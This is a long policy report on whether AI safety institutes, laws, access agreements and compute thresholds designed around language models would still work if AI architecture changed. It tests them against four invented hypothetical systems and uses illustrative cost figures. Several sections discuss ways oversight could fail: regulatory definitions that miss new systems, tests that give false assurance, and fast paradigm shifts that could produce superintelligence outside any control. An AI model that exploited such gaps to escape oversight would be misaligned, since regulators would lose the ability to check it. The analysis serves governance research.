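# Would the AI safety institutions built for language models keep their value if AI architecture changed?

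## What governments have built since 2023, and what a change of architecture would mean

AI safety institutions are the public bodies, laws and working arrangements through which governments try to find and limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Nearly all of them date from 2023 or later, and their designers mostly had large language models (LLMs) in mind, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some researchers expect a different kind of system to overtake LLMs. If they are right, governments will have institutes, contracts, tests and trained people suited to a technology that is no longer in the lead. It is unclear how much of that would still work, and the answer probably differs a good deal from one item to the next.

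### The inventory

The best-known institution governments have built since 2023 is the AI safety institute. Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, define it as a state-backed body that evaluates AI systems, does safety research and passes information between governments, companies and universities, generally without any direct power to regulate. Britain started the first in April 2023 as a taskforce on foundation models, the broad class of general-purpose models that includes LLMs. It is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The United States announced its own institute that November. It has since been renamed twice and is now, according to its official page, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, housed at NIST, the federal standards agency. CAISSI leads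 unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

In the European Union, by contrast, the safety unit sits inside the AI Office, which also implements the EU AI Act, so the same office handles testing and enforcement. Japan set up an institute in early 2024, and Canada, Singapore, South Korea and France also have institutes or equivalent bodies. A network founded in 2024 has ten members: the eight already mentioned, plus Australia and Kenya. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members met in Seoul this year and completed their first joint guidance for outside evaluators, which covers matters such as choosing benchmarks and keeping results comparable. Britain coordinates the network, a role the UK government announced, along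 with the network's new name, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

Institutes depend on agreements with developers for pre-deployment access, which lets outside evaluators test a model before its public release. CAISI has such agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). The newest, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, also cover assessments after release and joint research, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). These agreements are voluntary in the United States. Under President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, the government could get access for up to 30 days before a developer shares a model with other trusted partners, but the order does not authorise compulsory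 licensing, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains.

Some laws go further and place duties on developers. The EU AI Act covers developers of general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish how they manage severe risks. Congress has passed nothing comparable, although Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan support for a mandatory risk framework. One pending bill, the American AI Security Act, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release.

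The same European and state laws created channels for developers to report serious incidents to a public authority. CAISSI has added guidance for companies, which NIST lists as key practices for incident readiness and response during training and evaluation. Audit arrangements are newer and less binding. An international management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, lets outside auditors certify how an organisation manages its AI work. In autumn 2026 the heads of leading AI companies signed voluntary White House commitments to internal evaluations, independent external audits and oversight by their boards, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

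Governments have also hired technical staff. AISI says it has over 100, some of them senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Kore and Dhawan reported just over 30 technical researchers at an earlier stage. Few governments employed such people before 2023.

Every item on the list is an asset, meaning something built to govern AI that governments can use again, whether an organisation, a law, a contract, a test suite, a reporting channel or a trained team. Some of these assets are more closely tied to language models than others. CAISI's mandate refers only to commercial "AI systems" and never mentions language models, so its wording would not need to change if the technology did. The network's guidance covers inference settings (the choices that govern how a model generates its output) and capability elicitation (drawing out the best performance that a model can give), and both come from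 the practice of testing LLMs.

### How developers make a language model

An LLM is a neural network that developers train to predict text, often together with images or sound, and then train further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. The network is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights.

The first stage is pre-training. Software splits a vast collection of web pages, books and program code into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is near zero when p is close to 1 and rises to 4.6 when p is 0.01. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. After trillions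 of tokens, the network can continue almost any text plausibly and has learned a great deal of grammar, fact and programming in the process.

A network in this state may continue a question instead of answering it. Developers therefore train it on examples of good answers and on human or automated judgements of which of two answers is better. They then give it problems with checkable solutions, such as in mathematics or coding, and reinforce the patterns of work that led to correct results. Finally, they freeze the weights and release a fixed version, which evaluators can question in plain language and whose answers they can read.

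Training compute measures the arithmetic that all this takes. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. For a standard LLM a rule of thumb gives

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Each token costs about two operations per weight when the network makes its prediction and about four more when the program works out the corrections. A model with 400 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens comes to 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. To give a feeling for the scale: a data-centre chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need some 7,000 hours for 10^22 FLOP, which a small firm can rent without much thought, and some 70 million hours for 10^26.

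The FLOP count measures how much computation went into training. It doesn't measure the quality of the data or the method, or include the computation the finished model uses to answer. Lawmakers still adopted it, because the largest training runs have tended to produce the most capable models and because a developer can estimate the count in advance. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty or presumption applies. The EU AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, and California's law sets one at 10^26.

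### What counts as an architecture shift

An architecture shift is a change in how developers build or train the most capable AI systems, large enough that rules, tests or skills made for LLMs no longer apply as they stand. Engineers use "architecture" to mean the design of the network, which in nearly all LLMs is the transformer. They would call a different design a new architecture even if it still learned from text and answered in text, but that change might barely affect a safety institute's work. A transformer that learned only from robot data could make most of the institute's tests useless, even though the network design would be the same.

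Steady improvement does not count as a change of architecture. Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a review of November's AI news, reports that Alibaba's Qwen4-Max uses 35 per cent fewer tokens than its predecessor at its high-effort reasoning setting and costs about 60 per cent less per task. Evaluators run the same tests on it as before. A new name does not count either. Trump has ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", but his order defines the new term, for now, as the same technologies the old one covered. TechRadar called the change linguistic rather than architectural.

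Reasoning models and agents are harder to classify, but both count as extensions of the LLM under the definition above. Reasoning models write out long intermediate working before they answer. Agents run an LLM in a loop in which it chooses an action, such as a web search or a command on a computer, receives the result and chooses again. Both gave evaluators plenty of new work. Singapore's institute has published advice on testing whole AI systems rather than models alone, and AISI reports that the network's next round of guidance will concentrate on agents. Evaluators still start from tools they already have, because the underlying system takes instructions in words, leaves a record that people can read and has weights that stay fixed.

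However, the line between extending an architecture and replacing it is blurred. An LLM that keeps notes in an external memory is an extension, but one that rewrites its own weights every night is getting close to a new architecture. Small steps could add up to such a change without any single announcement marking it.

### The candidates

The alternative with the most prominent advocate is the world model, a system that learns to predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award in 2018 and was chief AI scientist at Meta, founded AMI Labs to build one. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) names his method, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. Training hides part of an input, such as the next second of a video, and the network predicts an abstract summary of the hidden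 part instead of every pixel. A system that can do this for several possible actions can compare the predicted results and pick a plan without needing language.

Systems that learn from experience don't depend on human records. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward), argued that agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their actions over long periods. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company based on that idea. Brain-like learning takes its design from neuroscience. The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta, copies the columns of the human neocortex. Its many small units each learn objects by moving around them, then combine their results by voting on what they have found.

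Continual learning means that a system keeps changing its weights after release. The long-standing obstacle is that new learning tends to overwrite what the system learned before. In 2025, Google researchers proposed a remedy called Nested Learning, in which different parts of a model update at different speeds.

Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules and logic. A loose version of this already works, and it has produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's LLM, Claude. He released it on 20 November 2026 as some 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every logical step holds. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes Claude as statistical and fuzzy,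 and the checker as literal and rigid. The LLM is still central to this approach, whereas in a full neuro-symbolic system the logical part would do much more of the work.

### The dispute over whether a shift will come

LeCun left Meta because he regards LLMs as a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina's (2026) report from a conference in July. He repeated his argument in Seoul in October, saying that predicting the next word works very well where sequences are predictable, as in coding and mathematics, but that most of what happens in the physical world is far less predictable than language. His evidence is mainly that no robot has the abilities of a ten-year-old and no car drives itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice.

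He also argues from quantities of data, as Kiến Thức's *Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* sets out. A typical LLM trains on about 20 trillion tokens at roughly 3 bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 100 terabytes (the multiplication gives 115). So a small child has seen as much data as the largest models have read, all of it about the physical world. The comparison is only suggestive, because bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn. One second of vision mostly repeats the second before, while a page of text already condenses somebody's thinking.

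Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, argues instead that LLMs reason unreliably because they lack stable internal models of what they discuss, and he wants hybrids with symbolic components. Many researchers shared at least his general doubt. In a survey for a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76 per cent of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The figure is often cited, but it predates most of the recent progress and concerns scaling alone, whereas developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning as well.

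The results of LLM-based systems up to late 2026 are hard to reconcile with the claim that the technology has hit a limit. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain the Lean language and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in a proof by Levent Alpöge, who worked with Claude. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted it. Xinhua notes that human mathematicians have yet to review the argument. Only Alpöge can say how much of the credit belongs to Claude, and he works for Anthropic, which makes it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." In security, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during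 testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

Neither result counts against LeCun's claim, because he had already conceded mathematics and code to LLMs. They are stronger evidence against Marcus, though he could reply that a symbolic checker made the proof trustworthy. A smaller result in the same PYMNTS report does bear on LeCun's claim. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, from a family of robot models that grew out of the company's LLMs, sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate. This shows that models developed from LLMs can do physical work, but sorting parts is one task in an orderly factory and falls far short of what a ten-year-old can do in a kitchen.

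League tables of AI models are less conclusive than they seem. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in mid-November, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. But the index ranks models by their performance on text and code, so it could not rank a machine that can plan a route through any building but produces no text.

Much of the debate confuses whether LLMs can reach human-level intelligence with whether something else will take the lead. LLMs might keep improving and still lose to a method that does the same work for a hundredth of the cost. They might even speed up their own replacement, if researchers use them to search for new designs. LeCun might be right about the physical world while the dangers that CAISSI tests for, in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, still come from systems that read and write. And if LLM developers absorb the rival ideas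 one at a time, the critics could win the scientific argument without any shift that matters to an institute. The evidence so far does not settle which of these will happen, and a government planning for ten years cannot safely assume any one of them.

### Four imagined systems

"A different architecture" is too vague to test a law or a contract against, so this report uses four hypothetical systems. Their figures are invented, and chosen so that each system doesn't fit some practice that governments developed for LLMs.

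| System | Training | What it does | Nearest research programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-trained planner | 10^26 FLOP on video and robot data | Plans and acts in many settings; produces no text, images or video | World models |
| Low-compute learner | 10^22 FLOP, by a small firm | Learns a wide range of skills, language included, from its own experience | Learning from experience; brain-like learning |
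| Continual learner | 10^24 FLOP before release | Goes on learning in use, so that no fixed version exists to test | Continual learning |
| Composite system | Many small models, solvers and memories, each under 10^23 FLOP | Performs general work together, though no part is general alone | Neuro-symbolic systems |

The video-trained planner's training run is as large as any that lawmakers had in mind, so an authority that counts FLOP would know about it in advance. But the planner can't answer questions or produce text, so an evaluator who wants to know whether it could help with a chemical weapon would have to put it in a laboratory, real or simulated, and watch what it does.

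She could talk to the low-compute learner as usual if she knew it existed. Training it takes a ten-thousandth of the computation used to train the planner, far below the European and Californian thresholds, and its maker may never have dealt with a safety institute.

Pre-deployment access is based on the assumption that the model tested in March is the same one sold in April. A continual learner keeps learning from its customers after release, so the March results describe an earlier version of the system. If separate copies learn separately, two customers may soon have different systems.

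The composite system makes it unclear what to test. Each component might pass an evaluation, or be too limited to need one, while only the assembled system, which a different company may have put together, has the dangerous ability. The composite system is also the closest of the four to current practice. Meta's Muse Ember, a cheap model at $0.10 per million input tokens, is meant to handle repetitive tasks while a bigger model plans. The composite system would have no bigger model.

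## What it means for an institution to be transferable

An institution is transferable if it would still do its job after a change in AI architecture, and adapting it would take much less money and time than building a new one. To judge this, we need to know whether the institution depends on a feature of LLMs, of any powerful AI, or of government alone.

### What an asset depends on

A written questionnaire about nerve agents depends on LLMs because it needs a system that reads and answers in words. An incident hotline only needs somebody to notice that an AI system did damage and be willing to report it, which should be possible with nearly any powerful AI. A security clearance, a legal power to demand documents and a yearly budget don't depend on AI at all.

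Most assets have several parts, some of which transfer better than others. Suppose an institute has a chemical-weapons evaluation made up of several hundred written questions, software that puts them to a model and scores the answers, a classified judgement about which steps in making a weapon most amateurs fail at, and a few chemists with clearance to discuss it. If the institute had to test the video-trained planner, the questions and most of the software would be useless. The judgement about the hard steps would still hold, since it concerns chemistry, and the chemists could use it to design a task in a simulated laboratory. The whole evaluation would still work on the low-compute learner.

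Whether an asset is transferable depends on the particular change. The claim that a test suite "transfers" has no definite meaning until someone names the new system.

### Asset specificity

Economists have long used a similar idea, asset specificity. *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson's Nobel lecture (2009), defines assets as specific if their owners cannot redeploy them to other uses or users "without loss of productive value". A lorry can carry anybody's goods, but a press tool that stamps the door of one car model is nearly worthless to anyone else. Williamson used the distinction to explain why firms make some things themselves. Once a supplier has bought equipment that only one customer needs, the two depend on each other, and an ordinary market contract works badly when something unexpected happens.

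Williamson describes several forms of specificity, including physical equipment, human skill, assets dedicated to one customer, and reputation. A safety institute has all of these: test software, staff know-how, secure connections to one developer's models, and a name that other developers trust. The analogy is limited because Williamson mostly considers moving an asset to another buyer, where the market puts a price on the lost value. A safety institute would be moving its assets to another AI architecture, and the loss would be dangers that nobody finds.

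In Williamson's account, specificity can grow without anyone choosing it, because people learn by doing. An institute that hires general scientists may end up with specialists in questioning LLMs because that is what they do every day. Williamson also notes that a designer can make a product less specific, though at some sacrifice in performance. An institute could replace its questions with practical tasks that any system able to act could attempt, but each task would take longer to set up than a questionnaire and would produce one result instead of hundreds. The institute would probably learn less about this year's LLMs but be better prepared for other kinds of AI.

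Williamson also proposed judging reforms by what he called remediableness, which means comparing an existing arrangement only with feasible alternatives and taking into account what it would take to put them in place. A new institute, free of old habits, might handle the video-trained planner better than AISI could, but it would first have to find a building, hire people, get them security clearances and persuade developers to talk to it.

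### Value kept, cost of adapting, time to adapt

An institution's transferability has three parts, which are better measured separately. The first is how much of its old job it can do, unchanged, on the first day after an architecture shift. The second is the money and labour needed to bring it back to full use, and the third is how long that takes. The second and third should be compared with what it would take to build a new institution from nothing.

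The three can differ widely for a single asset. A statute that covers only systems producing text would keep none of its value for the video-trained planner. A lawyer could draft an amendment in an afternoon for almost no money, but parliament might take three years to pass it. A simulated laboratory would be expensive, but an institute with enough money could buy one within weeks.

### The argument for building early

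The argument for building institutions now, before anyone knows the architecture, has four premises:

1. The first really dangerous AI may not be an LLM.
2. Much of what an institution needs does not depend on the architecture.
3. Institutions take years to build.
4. A shift may leave less time than that.

If all four hold, building early pays even if LLMs never become dangerous.

The first premise asks only for a possibility, and the dispute over LLMs leaves plenty of room for one. Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, puts a number on it with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about t more. In its usual form, the chance that it ends within the next x years is

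P = x / (t + x)

The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally important successor within three years is 3 / (9 + 3), or 25 per cent. Alexander dates deep learning to 2010 and gives a 25 per cent chance of an equally large advance within about five years. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on which discovery we count from. If we count from the reasoning methods of 2024, which are also on Alexander's list of landmarks, the chance reaches 25 per cent in only eight months. The rule therefore supports little more than the claim "may not be an LLM".

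The second premise has support from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who do not expect a dramatic shift. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect its effects to take decades. They recommend resilience, meaning steps taken in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They call several of these steps "no regret" policies, useful whatever happens to AI: more technical expertise in government, transparency duties for developers, reporting of adverse events, and protection for whistleblowers. None of the four depends on a system that produces text. The support is indirect because Narayanan and Kapoor chose these policies to hold up under disagreement about how dangerous AI is, not under a change of architecture. A reporting duty could meet their standard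 and still fail after such a change if its legal definition left out the new system.

### How long institutions take

Four cases since 2021 give a rough idea of build times.

| Asset | First public step | First working result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Taskforce announced, April 2023 | Test results on five LLMs published, May 2024 | 13 months |
| US institute | Announced, November 2023 | Pre-deployment test published jointly with the UK, November 2024 | 12 months |
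| California's frontier AI law | First bill, February 2024 (vetoed that September) | SB 53 in force, January 2026 | 23 months |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | AI Act proposed, April 2021 | Duties apply, August 2025; enforcement powers, August 2026 | 52 and 64 months |

"Years" is therefore accurate for laws but slightly too strong for institutes, which produced something useful in about one year. However, both institutes could recruit people from companies and universities who already knew LLMs. A later institute might lack that advantage, because there would be hardly anyone to hire if only a few laboratories had worked on the new method. Publishing a first test is also a low bar for calling an institute built.

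The European case includes something close to a natural experiment. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during the negotiations, and legislators wrote most of the present rules for these models after that. Adapting the existing bill, which already sketched out fines and authorities, was quicker than making a new law, but developers' duties still began only 33 months after ChatGPT appeared.

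How much time a shift would leave is far less certain. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, expects a new method to go from looking irrelevant to far exceeding human ability in almost everything within zero to two years. A commenter on the post who disputes much of this expects six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that factories needed nearly 40 years to get much out of electric power, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. That is good evidence about productivity but weaker evidence about misuse, since a criminal with a dangerous system doesn't have to wait for businesses to reorganise.

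Under the longer of these estimates, an institute that takes a year to build could be in place in time, but a law usually could not. Both would be in place even later if a government did not notice the new method right away.

### An illustration

Take the chemical-weapons evaluation again, with the video-trained planner as the new system. All the figures are invented and serve only as an illustration.

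| | Adapt the existing evaluation | Build one from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Value on the first day | 30% | 0% |
| Cost from then on | £12 million | £40 million |
| Time to full use | 9 months, at an even pace | 18 months, with nothing usable in the first 12 |
| If two years are available | Ready with 15 months to spare | Ready with 6 months to spare |
| If six months are available | About 77% ready | 0% ready |

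The 77 per cent comes from the 30 per cent that the institute starts with, plus six-ninths of the missing 70.

With two years available, both governments are ready. The one that built early saves £28 million at this stage, but it also paid £40 million for the original evaluation and an assumed £10 million a year to maintain it. If the shift comes five years later and LLMs never did any harm, it has spent £102 million, against £40 million for the government that waited. The extra £62 million got it a working evaluation nine months sooner, so on these figures waiting looks sensible.

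With six months' warning, the same £62 million makes the difference between a mostly working evaluation and none. With no warning, the cost and time of adapting no longer matter, and the early builder has only its 30 per cent. Which of the three quantities deserves attention therefore depends on the time available. It is cost when there are years, the time to adapt when there are months, and the value kept when there is no time.

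The conclusion that building early is worthwhile even if LLMs never become dangerous is therefore too strong. The £62 million is an insurance premium, and whether it is worth paying depends on how likely the six-month case is. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to this calculation because they think there is no sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, given that we have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model. They want governments to prefer policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the main assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong.

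In practice the premium should be smaller than in the example, because governments already pay for institutes to test LLMs for reasons unrelated to a later change in architecture. They would pay extra only for generality, such as adding practical tasks to the questionnaires, which costs much less than a whole institute.

### Waiting until the architecture is known

The most natural reply to all this is to wait. The best support for waiting comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, although they want some capacity built now. They write that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about an industrial world but "futile to try to predict electricity or computers". They also warn that regulation tends to fix categories too early, while products and supply chains are still changing. One could conclude that any rule written today for world models will not fit the world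 models that are eventually built.

This is a convincing objection to detailed rules for a particular architecture. It is much weaker against hiring chemists or creating a power to demand documents, because neither requires a prediction. It seems sensible to build general capacity early and leave technical detail to instruments that officials can change quickly.

Waiting is also risky if some options disappear in the meantime. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. It rates several as almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the arrival of new paradigms. Barnett recommends acting well before the point of no return, because nobody may recognise it when it comes.

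Yet the regime that Barnett wants to keep possible depends on limits to training compute and on monitored data centres. He acknowledges that a dramatically more efficient paradigm could make this approach obsolete, and part of his answer is to restrict some AI research as well. His paper is a good argument for acting early, but the investment it proposes is highly specific to the current way of building AI. A government could accept his reasoning about keeping options open and still fund different options.

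### False assurance

A safety institution whose tests suit only older AI systems could be worse than none. If it reports that it found no danger, and its tests could not have found any, ministers and the public will be reassured for no good reason. Tests have already measured the wrong thing in medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that the software company Epic sold hospitals a sepsis prediction tool that had done well in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so part of its apparent predictive ability came from diagnoses that doctors had already made.

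Byrnes argues that because public campaigns about AI risk concentrate on LLMs, researchers who want to replace LLMs with something more powerful can present themselves as allies of safety. They describe their work as "controllable" or "robust", and he thinks most of them believe it. He expects them to convince government regulators too. An institution that treated "dangerous AI" and "LLM" as synonyms would be easy to convince.

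An institute can reduce this risk by stating what each test covers and by reporting "not tested" where it has no valid method. This is easy to adopt but probably hard to keep up when a minister wants a yes or a no. Abolishing the institute wouldn't remove the problem, because developers would still publish their own reassuring results. Still, the objection changes how to count the value kept, because thirty per cent of an evaluation is useful only if its users know how much is missing.

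### Too fast for any institution

Byrnes does not think LLMs will ever scale to superintelligence, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects superintelligence to come from a different learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human cortex, and he takes the cortex as proof that such an algorithm exists. He guesses that training a human-level system would need about a thousandth of the compute used for LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22, which is within a factor of two of the low-compute learner's compute.

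He expects perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research between the first impressive result and superintelligence. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train such a system. It would probably not go on sale before reaching superintelligence, because its makers would still be experimenting with it. Pre-deployment access is of no use if there is no deployment, and he thinks knowing the location of every large data centre would help only marginally.

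The commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* answers that a complete version of the new method would have weaker versions before it. People would combine these with LLMs and run them on large clusters well before the method became efficient enough for a gaming PC. He expects a system to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a single graphics card. He also notes that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human skill. Byrnes replies that the early versions will not impress anyone, because LLMs will do the same things better until the method is nearly finished.

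Neither Byrnes nor his critic can settle this with present evidence. Byrnes offers his figures as guesses and defends his compute estimate elsewhere, while his critic extrapolates from games and the history of LLMs. If Byrnes is right, few of the assets that governments have built would matter much. But he advises starting on alignment research and sandbox test protocols (procedures for trying out a system in isolation) while the new method is still obscure. He also writes of some governance measures that "slightly helpful is still helpful", which is less dismissive than his forecast suggests.

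Alexander also argues for a short timetable, but for a different reason. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and developers spent most of that time scaling up. Now that the data centres exist, he argues, if someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly give it enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain. He was addressing people who treat the need for a new paradigm as a reason not to worry, but his argument also counts against waiting for the discovery before building an institute.

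The two routes have opposite consequences for existing institutions. Alexander's route produces the new system inside a handful of companies with enormous data centres. Governments know those companies, have agreements with several of them and have staff who can contact them directly. The tests might be useless, but the contacts and agreements would keep most of their value. Byrnes's route could produce the system in a small group that no official has heard of. A government that wants to be ready for both routes needs good relations with the large developers and a way to deal with developers it doesn't know.

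### Safety as a permanent task

In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025), Casper disagrees with treating a shift as a single event that institutions are either ready for or not, as the argument so far has done. He observes that earlier AI safety research agendas concentrated on problems quite unlike today's main ones, and he sees no reason to expect better foresight now. He prioritizes government capacity, transparency and accountability, and preparation for disasters. He compares AI with nuclear technology, where engineers can make reactors and bombs work as intended, but people remain in danger from nuclear war for institutional reasons.

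A transferable institute would treat adaptation as ordinary work. An institute that replaces a fifth of its tests every year has the staff, budget and habits for doing so, and would presumably need less time to make a large change than one that had kept the same tests for a decade. Institutes gain this practice only by operating for some time, so a government that founds one after the architecture changes cannot buy it.

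A commenter on Casper's essay objects that the task isn't permanent, because within a few decades systems much more capable than people will transform institutions so thoroughly that today's institutional problems become obsolete. Casper answers that they disagree about whether human institutions will lose control to some small regime, which he thinks is unlikely. Even if the commenter is right, there would be a critical period of up to a few decades. An institute that took one year to build and five to become competent could be useful for most of that period, provided it survived changes of government.

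## Whether legal definitions would cover systems that are not language models

A duty to publish, report or allow an inspection applies only to what the law's definitions cover. If a definition leaves out a new system, a regulator may have staff, money and powers but no right to use them on it. None of the main statutes mentions language models by name. Some define the systems they cover by what those systems can do, and others by how developers trained them. The narrowest text, a set of European guidelines, relies partly on the kind of output a system produces.

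### Definitions of AI in general

Congress enacted the US government's definition of artificial intelligence, section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code, in January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT was released. It covers a "machine-based system" that, given "human-defined objectives", makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments (Mondaq, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*). The statute adds that such systems perceive their surroundings, abstract their perceptions into models and use those models to work out options, a description that fits the video-trained planner better than a chatbot.

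Only the phrase "human-defined objectives" might exclude the low-compute learner, which picks many of its own intermediate goals. A lawyer could argue that no human defined those goals, but the learner's maker decided what to reward, which is probably enough to satisfy the definition. The EU AI Act avoids the problem because its definition of an "AI system" in Article 3(1) covers "explicit or implicit objectives" without specifying who must set them. It also allows for a system that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", which is what makes the continual learner unusual.

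All four test systems count as AI under the US federal and EU definitions, but so do most spam filters. Legislators could define AI this broadly because meeting the definition has few legal consequences by itself. The federal definition mainly determines what agencies may include in AI research programmes and standards work. In the EU, the duties attached to an AI system depend largely on its use, with strict rules for recruitment or policing and few for most other purposes. Legislators needed a smaller class for the duties aimed at the most capable AI, and both the EU and the American states defined it in terms of "models".

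### The EU's general-purpose AI model

The EU AI Act defines "general-purpose AI model" in Article 3(63). The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, changed many other parts of the Act, including the definition of "safety component". Article 3(63) still has the wording adopted in 2024, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

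The definition begins with "an AI model, including where such an AI model is trained" on a large amount of data by self-supervision. Pre-training an LLM to predict the next token is self-supervised because the text itself supplies the answers. The word "including" makes self-supervision an example rather than a requirement. If the drafters had written "which is trained" instead, the definition would have excluded the low-compute learner, which gets most of its skills from trial and reward.

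The model must also display "significant generality" and competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", though the Act sets no measure for either. The planner should qualify because it can find a route, stack a shelf and repair a pump. Its maker might argue that these are all one task, moving things about, but by the same reasoning everything an LLM does is one task, predicting tokens, and nobody accepts that argument for LLMs. The planner also meets the next condition, that others can build the model into a variety of products, because many robot manufacturers could use it.

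The last clause excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Steven Byrnes expects a scenario in which a small group reaches superintelligence while still experimenting. However capable its system became, the group would not have a general-purpose AI model in the Act's sense until it sold or released the system, or put it to certain uses that the Commission treats as equivalent. California's law applies earlier, to anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a covered model, but Byrnes's group would still fall outside it because it would use less compute than the law's threshold.

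### The Commission's narrower test

The term "significant generality" did little to help developers tell in advance whether the Act applied to them, so in July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with an indicative criterion. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio), or images or video from text. The Commission chose this figure because it is the compute typically used to train a model with one billion weights on a large dataset. By the rule of thumb that training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, that dataset would contain about 17 trillion tokens.

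The Commission chose these outputs because they allow flexible generation of content, and so a wide range of tasks. This was a sensible shortcut for the models on sale in 2025. It fails for the planner, which uses a thousand times the required compute but produces none of the listed outputs. The low-compute learner produces the right outputs but uses only a tenth of the required compute.

The Commission calls the criterion "not an absolute rule". A model that meets it may still fall outside the definition if it lacks generality, and the guidelines give the example of a large model trained only to transcribe speech. A model below the compute figure may still be general-purpose if it can do enough different things, which should bring the low-compute learner back within the definition. The Commission's published summary describes this second exception only for models with too little compute,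 but it should logically extend to models with the wrong kind of output, since the statute requires only generality. However, the guidelines' examples of models outside the definition also include ones built to play chess or video games and ones that simulate physical systems. These are excluded because they are narrow, but lawyers for the planner's developer would certainly cite them to argue that the planner is excluded too.

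The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so they largely decide what the Act covers in practice until a case reaches the court. A conventional LLM developer can quickly check both conditions, but the developer of a new kind of system gets no such signal that the Act applies to it. If the AI Office questioned that developer, the developer could cite the Commission's own test in its defence.

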